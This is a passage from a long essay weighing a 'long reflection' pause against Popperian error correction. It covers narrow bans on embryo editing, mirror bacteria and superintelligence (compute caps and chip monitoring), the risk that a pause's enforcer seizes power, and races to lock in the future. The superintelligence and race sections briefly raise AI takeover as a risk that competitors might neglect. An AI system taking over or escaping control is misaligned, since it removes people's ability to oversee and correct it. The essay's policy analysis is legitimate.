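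In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The following March, Eric Lander and colleagues called for a global moratorium in *Nature*. They asked governments not to allow anyone to create genetically modified children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself if it first gave public notice and held a proper debate. Their proposal exempted research on embryos that nobody would implant and treatments that change only the patient's own body cells.

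He Jiankui carried out his experiment largely in secret, and most of the world learned of it from a journalist. But a ban on editing can still work despite a few violations like this, because two girls with altered DNA make no noticeable difference to the human gene pool. Lock-in would require millions of parents to make similar choices over many generations. Governments can therefore punish offenders afterwards, as a Chinese court did when it sent He to prison, and do not need to spy on couples beforehand.

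The wording of such limits still matters. Since 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials that involve heritable changes to embryos. This also blocks trials of mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use part of a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain severe diseases. Britain shared the aim of preventing designer babies, but its parliament legalised mitochondrial donation as an exception in 2015, and children have been born there as a result.

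A ban on mirror bacteria would have to prevent every violation. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Mirror bacteria could not evolve from existing life, but a laboratory might eventually build them.

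Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists include some who had once hoped to do so. They think these bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and would also evade the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria. They cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, and they do not believe any countermeasure could reverse the spread. Built-in safeguards would not help much, since someone else could remove them.

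They would prohibit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. They would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. But they want no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs and research, and they say that much work on synthetic cells should continue. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the scientists who joined the call describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of research with as few limits as possible, and treat this case as an exception.

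The exception is easier to make because the useful things are not the dangerous ones. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* quotes Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, as saying that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Oehm wants to draw the line well before the final step, so that crossing it slightly wouldn't put the world at risk.

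Scientists disagree about which steps toward mirror bacteria a ban should cover. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, would make it easier to manufacture mirror molecules, but it would also bring researchers closer to making mirror bacteria. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady would rather nobody built one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is so great. He says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Researchers can test both claims without building a mirror bacterium, so a ban on building one would still let them look for evidence against the ban.

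So far the prohibition has rested mostly on restraint. A commentary in Think Global Health argues that this will not be enough if the technology becomes feasible, because a determined person would be very hard to stop. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. A policy brief from the United Nations University proposes a global forum to agree on clear red lines.

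### What a list leaves out

Governments can only ban what somebody has thought of. A list of banned acts written in 1950 could not have included editing an embryo's DNA, since nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953. Even when a danger is known, governments may take a long time to address it. According to BBC Science Focus, scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China all funded work towards it afterwards, in some cases as recently as 2019.

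One solution is to forbid a category of research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal agencies from funding work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which species it can infect, and "enhancing the harmful consequences" of it, which according to a footnote includes creating mirror organisms.

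The footnote is much clearer than the list. A biologist knows whether she is trying to build a mirror bacterium, but she may not know whether an experiment on an ordinary virus has a substantial risk of changing its host range. If she thinks her work may have met that description, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such research, she can lose federal funding for up to five years, so she will be tempted to avoid anything close to it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) describes scientists who favour tighter regulation but fear that the vague wording will make the rules more confusing. The policy also does not stop privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money.

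Governments could instead keep the list specific and add to it as they learn. But a commission with the power to add any act it considered irreversible would soon resemble the enforcers of a general pause. Letting experts propose additions and having legislatures vote on each one would be safer. This process would sometimes be too slow, but a commission that nobody could restrain might also lead to lock-in.

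Permitted changes can also add up. Suppose the list covers every act with more than a 5% chance of locking in something important, and people then make a hundred permitted changes, each with a 1% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them causes lock-in is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The list would do even less to prevent the spread of the car, because no single car purchase had an appreciable chance of locking anything in. Extending the list to such purchases would bring back all of Hanson's objections.

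People can respond to some gradual changes as they happen. A city that regrets its dependence on cars can close streets and run more buses, even if it cannot recover the town it used to be. This is much less comforting if the change is in people's values, because they may stop wanting to reverse it. Supporters of narrow bans have to accept that risk. It seems worth accepting if the alternative is a government that supervises how people's values change, but defenders of the long reflection will feel that those supporters have given up much of what the reflection was for.

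### A ban on superintelligence

Artificial intelligence makes it much harder to keep a ban narrow, because the same chips and methods serve many purposes. On 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), a group that included Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The full text, reproduced in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), calls for a prohibition on its development, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

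Signatories describe the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both descriptions are defensible, because the prohibition is a safety standard if developers can meet its conditions fairly soon and a ban if they cannot. The statement does not say who would decide whether developers had met the conditions.

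It also names a result, and developers cannot be sure in advance which training run would produce that result. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out what governments would have to forbid in practice. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training any new AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The agreement would therefore prohibit training another model like it, but people could keep using the original.

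The coalition would also have to know where the computing power was. Governments would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory and inspect how people used them. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

These limits would have to become stricter over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve now after

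log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and a single chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Faster progress would shorten both periods. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. To avoid this, they would restrict research into better algorithms as well. Officials would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, though perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

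Banning one kind of machine in this way means controlling chips, data centres and a field of research. Scher and colleagues admit that the research restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", but hope they would do negligible damage elsewhere. Their proposal would let people keep using current AI systems and develop specialised ones, such as self-driving cars. It is still far narrower than the long reflection, since nobody would have to stop settling space or having children. But it is a general pause for one field, and sick people might have to wait longer for treatments that more capable AI could have discovered.

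Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but expect a far greater danger of authoritarian rule if development continues. A company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power, and the agreement would allow time to prepare institutions first. If they are right about what superintelligence could do, this is a strong reply, because Popper's argument against tolerating bullies would apply to those few people. But the coalition would still be just as hard to correct. Its executive council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and most of the world's people could not vote either government out.

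The conditions for ending the ban could also multiply. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a multi-year record of reliably solving problems in making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, and until strong controls on misuse are in place. They add that world leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability. These are serious problems, but countries have struggled with all three for centuries. A ban that lasted until they were solved would become a long reflection on AI, even if its founders had not intended one.

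### Keeping a ban narrow

The best candidates for a narrow ban are physical acts that outsiders can recognise and that can be separated from the useful work around them. Making a complete mirror genome qualifies, because drug companies do not need one. Building superintelligence does not yet qualify, because researchers cannot say exactly where ordinary AI progress ends and the dangerous kind begins. A danger of extinction could still justify broad controls, but their supporters should then argue for them as broad controls and accept the much stronger safeguards that such controls require.

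Inspectors should monitor only the few places or materials that the banned act requires. If they find they must enter homes or question ordinary people about their work, the ban has changed, and a legislature should have to approve it again. Inspectors should also have no power to add to the list of banned acts.

The rules for repeal should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Countries can safely have the right to leave the Antarctic Protocol, because the world would survive a mine in Antarctica. With mirror bacteria, one country leaving the ban could be enough to cause the disaster, so leaving would have to be harder, and that makes it more important to have an independent body review the evidence. Scientists with no stake in the ban should review Perrin's objections, and if they find that he is right, governments should have to vote on whether to keep the ban.

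## Open options or working institutions: two meanings of error correction

A ban on mirror bacteria with an independent review would guard against two kinds of mistake. The ban would stop a laboratory from doing something nobody could undo, and the review would let people find out if the ban was unnecessary. Supporters and critics of the long reflection would both call this arrangement error correction, but supporters would be thinking of the ban and critics of the review.

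Defenders of the long reflection mostly call a mistake correctable if a better outcome is still within reach, while critics call it correctable if people and institutions are still finding mistakes and acting on them. A free election supports both kinds of correction. A long worldwide pause might keep better outcomes within reach but make people and institutions less able to find and fix mistakes, which helps explain why two groups that admire the open society disagree so sharply about it.

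The two sides fear different disasters. Ord, in a passage quoted in Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, says that humanity usually manages risk by trial and error, which "doesn't work at all when it comes to existential risk". If everyone is dead, nobody can learn from the mistake. Popper was more afraid of rulers. In the closing lines of his book, quoted at the head of *Popper's Proposal for Piecemeal Social Engineering*, he urges people "to look out for our mistakes" and hopes that they may then one day get power under control.

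### From noticing a mistake to changing it

Before people can correct a mistake, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices it.
2. Those who notice it can say so.
3. People with the power to change things respond.
4. The change is still possible.

The drug thalidomide went through all four. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, connected the drug with a wave of severe birth defects. He warned the company and told a meeting of doctors, a newspaper printed the story, and the company withdrew the drug within about two weeks of his first warning. But the correction was incomplete, because nobody could undo the injuries to the roughly 10,000 children the drug had harmed.

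A powerful person who notices a mistake may still respond badly. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1957 that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers so heavy that they might fall. Planners were measuring success by the amount of raw material that factories used. Khrushchev proposed attaching prices to things, but he wanted the planners to set them.

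Defenders worry most about whether change will still be possible, and critics about whether anyone will notice, speak up and respond. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these concerns can conflict. Suppose that without a pause, there is a 90% chance that somebody notices a given mistake, a 90% chance that they can then say so, and a 90% chance that those in power then respond. Suppose also that there is only a 60% chance that it is not too late. The chance of correcting the mistake is

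0.9³ × 0.6 ≈ 44%.

Now suppose that a pause raises the chance that it is not too late to 95%, but lowers each of the other three chances to 75%. The chance of correction falls slightly, to

0.75³ × 0.95 ≈ 40%.

If the pause lowered the other chances only to 80%, correction would become more likely than before, at about 49%. So to judge whether a pause makes correction more likely, one has to compare how much it keeps options open with how much it weakens criticism.

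### What a pause might do to criticism

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* gives the most detailed account of how a pause could make people worse at noticing mistakes. People who think badly about practical problems suffer for it. A tribe with foolish ideas about animals will go hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers will lose money. People who deal with such problems acquire habits of careful thought that are also useful in moral philosophy. The post's author suspects that a society without war, growth or new places to settle would lose some of these habits. The post gives the example of Japan between the 1630s and the 1850s, when the government severely restricted contact with foreigners. The author knows of no great advance that the country produced in that period.

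The Japanese example is weaker than it looks, because isolation did not stop the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū from removing a breast tumour under general anaesthesia in 1804, about forty years before Western surgeons began to use ether. But isolation did slow the spread of this useful discovery, since hardly anyone outside Japan could learn from him.

The investor Naval Ravikant raised a similar worry in *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), an interview with the Oxford physicist and admirer of Popper. He said that feedback from other people tends to lead people astray, while feedback from nature brings them closer to the truth. Deutsch replied that knowledge can grow in philosophy and morality too, even without physical tests. If someone claims that life is a dream, one can take the claim seriously and ask how the dreamer came to invent a stranger in a yellow suit. Deutsch thinks most ideas, even in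 physics, fail under this kind of questioning before anyone does an experiment.

If Deutsch is right, a paused society could still make moral progress by argument. A careful reader could find the flaws in Aristotle's defence of slavery without seeing abolition tried. But people can't discover by argument alone whether a new kind of school, court or family will work. MacAskill wants the reflection to include many different societies, with fairly free migration between them, so he would allow much practical experiment. How much harder the pause would make it to notice errors therefore depends on how much it forbids.

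People who notice a mistake may also become less willing to mention it. The post on stagnation compares universities with businesses. An investor will usually put up with a colleague's unpopular opinions if the colleague makes money, but academics depend on their peers for jobs, promotion and publication. Discouraging lying and brainwashing, as MacAskill suggests, would not help, because people can avoid an awkward line of research without lying. If all of humanity lived as academics do, the pressure to agree might be strong everywhere.

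A commenter on the post points out that people often dedicate themselves to a cause out of desperation about the state of the world. During the long reflection the worst problems would supposedly be under control, so fewer people might dedicate themselves in this way. The commenter considers this neither good nor bad in itself. It could make debate calmer, but many of the campaigners who exposed past moral errors, such as Benjamin Lay, were far from calm.

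Powerful people might also respond less well. In a growing economy, most people can become better off without taking anything from anyone else. The post argues that without growth, people would compete for shares of a fixed total and use moral arguments to support the conclusion that they deserved more. A government could then find it very hard to tell honest criticism from a disguised demand for money. However, the post acknowledges that MacAskill may not intend to stop growth.

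On the other hand, criticism takes time, and a delay before an irreversible step gives critics a chance to finish their work. Four years passed between the launch of thalidomide and Lenz's warning. If the drug had permanently affected everyone who ever came near it, a warning after four years would have been useless, however freely Lenz could speak.

### Open and closed options, good and bad institutions

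A society may have open options but poor institutions, or it may have good institutions but be unable to reverse a choice it has made. The table gives a historical case for each combination.

| | Institutions find and correct mistakes | Institutions fail to do so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Change is still possible** | The United States repeals Prohibition (1933) | China's famine (1959–61) |
| **Change is no longer practical** | The world eradicates smallpox (1980) | The Soviet Union drains the Aral Sea |

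Both sides can cite Prohibition as an example of error correction. In 1919 the United States amended its constitution to ban the sale of alcohol. Smuggling and organised crime followed, newspapers reported them, opponents campaigned freely, and politicians who favoured repeal won elections. Another amendment repealed the ban in December 1933, nearly fifteen years after the states had ratified the original one.

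In China, Mao Zedong's government forced farmers into huge communes in 1958 and took grain from them on the basis of wildly exaggerated harvest reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The government could have saved many of them at any time by taking less grain, but it kept exporting grain while people starved. Some officials knew what was happening. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao, who dismissed him and began a purge of other critics. For more than a year after that, the government could still have changed course to save lives but did not.

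This case fits MacAskill's observation, in his essay for Forethought, that rulers in a locked-in society could change course but will not. This creates some difficulty for anyone who equates correctability with open options, because Mao's China had plenty of open options if "open" means only that somebody could choose the better outcome. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a test based on how probable each outcome is, so outcomes that rulers will almost certainly refuse do not count as real possibilities. Judging how open the future is by that test requires knowing how rulers respond to criticism. The defenders' best definition of lock-in therefore already includes part of what the critics care about.

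Failing institutions can also close options that were open at first. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government whose power is secure for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He thinks the point of no return could come before anyone had the technology to make a regime permanent. China avoided this kind of entrenchment, partly because Mao's colleagues forced a retreat from the communes in the early 1960s and partly because he died in 1976.

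Smallpox is the opposite case. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate the disease, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The campaign at first relied on vaccinating whole populations. But during an outbreak in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a doctor named William Foege had run short of vaccine and vaccinated only people near each known case. The outbreak stopped, and his improvised method became central to the campaign. The last natural case was recorded in Somalia in 1977. Governments declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after expert commissions had checked country by country.

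A rule against all irreversible change would have forbidden the eradication of smallpox. Defenders of the long reflection do not want such a rule, since MacAskill welcomes changes that look good on nearly any moral view. Eradication is also a good example of piecemeal engineering, even though it covered the whole world. Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, stresses that Popper's method need not be small in scale. The method does require that people can learn that something is going wrong and then change it. The smallpox campaign met this requirement while it lasted, although its result was meant to be permanent.

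Governments have also preserved an option they could have closed. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the last known stocks of the smallpox virus. Health officials first planned to destroy them in the 1990s, but governments have repeatedly put off the decision, partly because some scientists want the virus for research on drugs and vaccines. Governments still debate the question in regular meetings and published reviews, and they have not needed to halt any other kind of change to do so.

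The Aral Sea, in Central Asia, shows what happens when both protections are missing. From about 1960 Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed it to grow cotton. They expected the sea to shrink but thought the cotton was worth more. Fishing towns ended up many kilometres from the shore, and the wind spread salt and pesticides from the dry seabed. The people who lived there could not vote the planners out, and censors kept most of the story out of the press until the 1980s. Kazakhstan has since restored part of the northern sea with a dam, but most of the southern sea is gone, and nobody has a realistic plan to refill it.

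People who think mainly about options will see the smallpox campaign and the Aral scheme as similar, since each made a large and lasting change, while those who think mainly about institutions will see the Aral scheme as more like the Chinese famine. I would not trust the first comparison very far, because it groups one of the best things governments have ever done with one of the worst.

### When the body that enforces the wait takes over

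The earlier example of option value concerned an irreversible project that was equally likely to be worth +100 or −60. Acting at once was worth 20 on average. Waiting for a report that was right 90% of the time was worth 42, if the delay itself lost no value and people acted on the report.

Somebody has to make everyone wait, however, and that body may seize the decision for itself. Let *k* be the probability that it does so and imposes an outcome worth −60. The pause is then worth

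(1 − *k*) × 42 − *k* × 60 = 42 − 102*k*.

This is more than 20 only if *k* is less than 22 ÷ 102, or about 0.22. So if the chance of capture is more than about 22%, it is better to act at once and accept the risk of a mistake.

A better report makes a greater risk of capture worth taking, but only up to a point:

| Accuracy of the report | Value of waiting without capture | Highest acceptable chance of capture |
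| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 26 | 7% |
| 80% | 34 | 15% |
| 90% | 42 | 22% |
| 100% | 50 | 27% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. In this example, even perfect knowledge would not justify an enforcer with a one-in-three chance of becoming a tyrant. If the delay also reduces the value of every outcome by 10, the limit for a report that is right 90% of the time drops to about 12%.

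The limit on the chance of capture falls much further if capture would be worse than an ordinary mistake. Suppose a captured pause led to a permanent dictatorship worth −1,000. With the 90% report and no loss from delay, pausing would then be better than acting at once only if the chance of capture was below about 2%.

The acceptable chance of capture per century also depends on how long the pause lasts. If the chance is the same in every century, it can be no more than about 0.24%, or one in 400, to keep the total below 22% over 10,000 years. For a pause of a single century, it could be as high as 22%.

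Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, give a reason to take this danger seriously. They discuss the argument that high enough stakes allow governments to use emergency powers that would normally be illegitimate. They reply that longtermists should worry about a government that in effect declared a perpetual emergency, because it might abuse its power, lock in bad values or become totalitarian. A body charged with protecting the entire future could always say that the stakes were high.

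The calculation is unfair to the pause in assuming that acting at once carries no risk of capture. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the same bad outcome without a pause, perhaps because a company or an army seizes power while everyone else is busy. Acting at once is then worth only 12, and the pause is better as long as its own risk of capture is below about 29%. Critics who point only to the risks of an enforcer therefore still have to show how much the pause adds to the danger.

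Gloor's objection, that unwise people may inherit the options, applies here too. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* calls the other side of option value "option disvalue". Keeping a choice open for wise descendants also leaves it available to anyone who seizes control.

### Deutsch's rule

Deutsch has proposed a moral rule that seems to satisfy both sides. In a dialogue between Socrates and the god Hermes in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he asks whether "the moral imperative not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" (as quoted on the site Quotewise) might be the only one, with all other moral truths following from it. Hall (2024) takes this dialogue as a starting point in *Do not destroy the means of error correction*.

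Deutsch explained the reasoning to Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016). All knowledge, moral as well as scientific, is guesswork that people can improve. Protecting the means of improving it is therefore more important than protecting any particular belief. An institution that suppresses the growth of moral knowledge could be right only if somebody already had the final truth. Deutsch thinks it follows directly that slavery is an abomination, presumably because slaveholders prevent other people from acting on their own ideas and criticising the system.

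Although the rule is about institutions, it prohibits several of the irreversible acts that defenders of the long reflection fear. Human extinction would destroy every means of correcting mistakes. Machines that enforced a constitution forever, or a ruler who designed citizens to be incapable of doubt, would destroy nearly all of them. The rule permits eradicating smallpox, which saved many lives and left people as free to criticise as before. Sorting irreversible acts by their effect on error correction is more sensible than sorting them by size or permanence.

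Some peaceful and comfortable societies also break the rule. Deutsch asked Harris to imagine people a million times richer than we are who all follow the same rituals and hardly ever suffer. He said this seemed to him "like hell". Such people might be like someone at the top of the highest mountain in Britain who has never heard of Everest. Because they hardly ever suffer, they don't complain, and they never find out what they are missing. A long reflection would at least aim to keep people looking for something better. But if debate became a ritual, with the same positions and replies every generation, those taking part would find it hard to tell.

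Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* describes how Deutsch contrasts open societies such as Athens with closed ones such as Sparta. He would probably be suspicious of any worldwide pause. In an interview with Deutsch, Ravikant brought up his argument against the precautionary principle, which says people should avoid innovations until they know they are safe. Deutsch argues that civilization has never followed this principle, so adopting it now would itself be a risky innovation. The same is true of the long reflection, which nobody has tried. This does not refute either idea, since an innovation can make people safer, as seat belts did, but supporters of a pause cannot treat it as the cautious default.

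Deutsch's rule does not cover everything that worries the defenders. In 1844 hunters killed the last known pair of great auks, a large flightless seabird, on an island off Iceland. The hunters destroyed nobody's means of correcting mistakes. People were still free to conclude that the killing was terrible, and they later passed laws to protect other birds, but they could not bring back the great auk. As with thalidomide, good institutions corrected the policy but could not undo the loss.

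Doing better next time is usually enough, but humanity may divide up the galaxy only once. If it did so unjustly, and the settlers could defend what they had taken, even excellent institutions might recognize the mistake without being able to undo it. Deutsch's general answer is that people can solve problems if they create the right knowledge. But he also told Harris that nothing is guaranteed, so his answer offers too little comfort to someone deciding whether to let the settlers launch.

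The rule also gives no guidance when two means of correction conflict. Suppose a government could prevent extinction only by reading everyone's letters. Extinction would end all criticism, but the surveillance would frighten many critics into silence. Someone who accepts the rule still has to estimate and compare the two dangers. Deutsch also doesn't seem to treat the survival of critics as an absolute requirement. He told Harris he could imagine situations in which it would be right for the human race to end its own existence, which is hard to reconcile with the rule being the only moral imperative.

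### How far one view can absorb the other

MacAskill, a defender of the long reflection, combines the two meanings in his account of viatopia, which lists both open options and good public deliberation. If both are necessary, a pause that silenced criticism would not lead to viatopia, and Popper's followers would have less to object to.

But the list doesn't cover cases where a society can improve one condition only by damaging the other, and the dispute is about those cases. The writer Wei Dai also doubts that the second condition is realistic. MacAskill wants a society in which better arguments win over time, but Dai objects that people strongly disagree about which arguments are better. He adds that most people seem to lack the mental capacity and philosophical tradition needed to reflect well on their values. Someone who agreed with Dai might want to leave the reflection to a small group,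 which is the outcome critics fear.

Another approach is to include good institutions in the definition of an option. A 2026 essay published by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, uses "optionality" to mean a civilization's room to respond to shocks, including unforeseen ones, rather than "the options currently available". It warns that a society may lose the ability to correct itself as crises and distrust build up. This is a useful correction to merely counting possible futures. However, if optionality covers open futures, stable food supplies, legitimate government and the ability to learn, a pause may increase it in one sense and reduce it in another, and using one word for all of them will hide the choice between them.

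I think the critics' meaning is the better starting point. An option is worth little if nobody in power will ever take it, whereas people with good institutions can decide which options to protect, as they did with the smallpox virus. There is also some evidence that such institutions serve the long term. Barrett and Schmidt cite arguments that democracies are better at experimenting, gathering feedback and preventing elites from taking over. The only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy, though this may be partly because most democracies are rich. They also note that elections encourage politicians to think about the next few years, and that future generations cannot vote. So the critics need to add a separate reason for caution about the rare choices that people can make only once.

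They also need to say more about the institutions. Shearmur, once Popper's assistant, complains that Popper said too little about them. Popper liked to quote Pericles, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but everyone can judge it. Shearmur asks how an ordinary citizen's judgment is supposed to reach the people who make the policy, and he does not think existing democracies do this well. Social media make it very easy for voters to express their feelings, but a useful criticism has to say what is wrong with a policy and preferably what would work better. Popper thought that people become more objective by arguing with others who see the world differently, and Shearmur fears that such arguments are becoming rarer.

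Shearmur's remedy would have surprised Popper. He wants institutions that give the best available expert knowledge a protected place in politics. Governments would disregard demands that conflict with it unless somebody could show the experts were wrong. Experts would have to explain themselves clearly and answer the public's questions. He admits this is a little like Plato's *Republic*. He also admits that some parts of economics are probably beyond him, although he studied the subject at university.

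Supporters of a pause could borrow this idea. If experts advised that an act was irreversible, it would have to wait until somebody had answered them in public. This would be much better than a commission that could forbid such acts. But it works best where experts have a record of successful predictions, as they do with epidemics. Nobody has such a record on what humanity should do with the galaxy, so the experts' advice on that question should carry much less weight.

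Popper's method assumes that people can reverse a reform that goes badly, but Shearmur points out that traditions are hard to restore once abandoned, and a government trying to reinvent them may do more harm. This should worry both sides. Criticising rulers and leaving office after losing an election are traditions of this kind. If a worldwide pause suspended contested elections for eighty years, hardly anyone who had voted in one would be alive to help organise the next.

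## Without coordination, would there be open pluralism or a race to lock in?

Critics of the long reflection expect that without an organised worldwide pause, the world would go on roughly as it is, with many independent societies trying different ways of life and learning from each other's mistakes. Defenders expect that powerful groups would hurry to settle the future before their rivals did. If the defenders are right, a pause may still be worth having even if it carries some risk of tyranny. Such a pause is much harder to justify if the critics are right.

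### The pressure to get there first

In a passage of *What We Owe the Future* that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill says he thinks it would be best to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. Once everyone knows that lock-in is "off the table, we remove the pressure to get there first". He fears that otherwise the competitors will neglect precautions against an AI takeover, or use military force to stay ahead.

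Such a race can start even if nobody wants to rule the world. Suppose two alliances believe that whoever first builds a certain machine will control the future, and each would be content if neither built it. If each suspects the other, both will start building, and each will take the other's work as proof of its suspicions.

Something similar happened in Africa in the 1880s. Bismarck had long doubted that colonies were worth their cost, but in 1884 Germany claimed several territories within a few months. Fear that a rival would take the land was one of several motives European governments had for claiming territory. They controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914.

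In Antarctica, governments did remove a reason to race for territory. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent by the 1940s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left the competing claims unresolved, but Article IV forbids new ones while the treaty is in force. Nothing a country does there during that time can strengthen or weaken an existing claim, so building a base early brings no legal advantage.

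In a footnote, Schliesser says that MacAskill is in effect describing a state of nature, or a "meta-coordination problem". To stop the race, somebody has to give assurances that all the rivals believe, but rivals who trusted anyone that much would be less likely to race. This makes coordination difficult, but rivals have managed it before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Antarctic Treaty during the Cold War.

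### Settling space on a first-come basis

A race could lead to lock-in even if nobody wins it. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill discusses *defence-dominance*, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If star systems turn out to be permanently easy to defend, the way people first divide them up could last indefinitely.

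Suppose three groups start launching settlement ships in the same decade, and can afford ships in the ratio 5:3:2. If each group keeps whatever it reaches first, they will end up with roughly a half, three-tenths and a fifth of the available star systems, and might hold the same shares a million years later. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Governments could agree on a principle for dividing the systems fairly, but if they chose a bad principle, its effects would last just as long. Groups might later trade systems or give them away, but what they could trade would still depend on what they started with.

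The European empires in Africa did not last in this way. Germany lost its colonies in the First World War, and most other African colonies became independent within about sixty years of the war. With permanent defence-dominance, nobody could take territory from its first owner by force. MacAskill does not say whether this would be good or bad overall. Conquest has caused much misery, but it has also been one of the main ways regimes end.

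A plural world could therefore also be a locked-in one. A hundred civilizations might hold different values, yet each might have a government that its subjects could not remove and no outsider could overthrow. We would have to apply Popper's test to each civilization separately, because we could infer very little from their number about whether they would pass.

The race could start within our own solar system. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill notes that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured a large share of it could turn a temporary technical lead into permanent superiority by outgrowing everyone else, without attacking anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that if different groups rush to settle space independently, humanity will find it far harder to agree on anything later,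 such as banning a powerful weapon or holding a period of reflection. Defenders of the long reflection therefore have a reason to seek agreement before settlement begins.

A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that one actor could dominate permanently, citing the difficulty of sending power and data between planets and the constant need for protection from radiation. This is a good objection to the idea of a single ruler of the solar system. But long distances would also make it harder to dislodge whoever settled somewhere first, so they may make fixed shares more likely.

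MacAskill's proposals are fairly modest. New laws and treaties could include a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement, perhaps with an exception for science. Other limits might apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance, because most of the people involved consider very rapid expansion into space vanishingly unlikely in the next few decades. Like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, the clause would remove one thing to compete for without restricting the rest of life.

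### Rivalry as a source of pluralism

Critics can reply that rivalry between independent powers has often kept values diverse. MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed for influence and none had yet won. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that this era is also known as the Warring States period. Renaissance Italy similarly combined political division, constant war and new ideas. Schliesser concludes that "the absence of empire is beneficial to value pluralism".

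Pluralism may also have peaceful sources. Plato and al-Farabi seem to have thought that values vary in democracies because people's passions do, and Max Weber attributed the variety to the division of labour. Schliesser does not recommend war. He thinks that people who fear rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empires and sustain cultural diversity, and he complains that MacAskill shows little interest in them.

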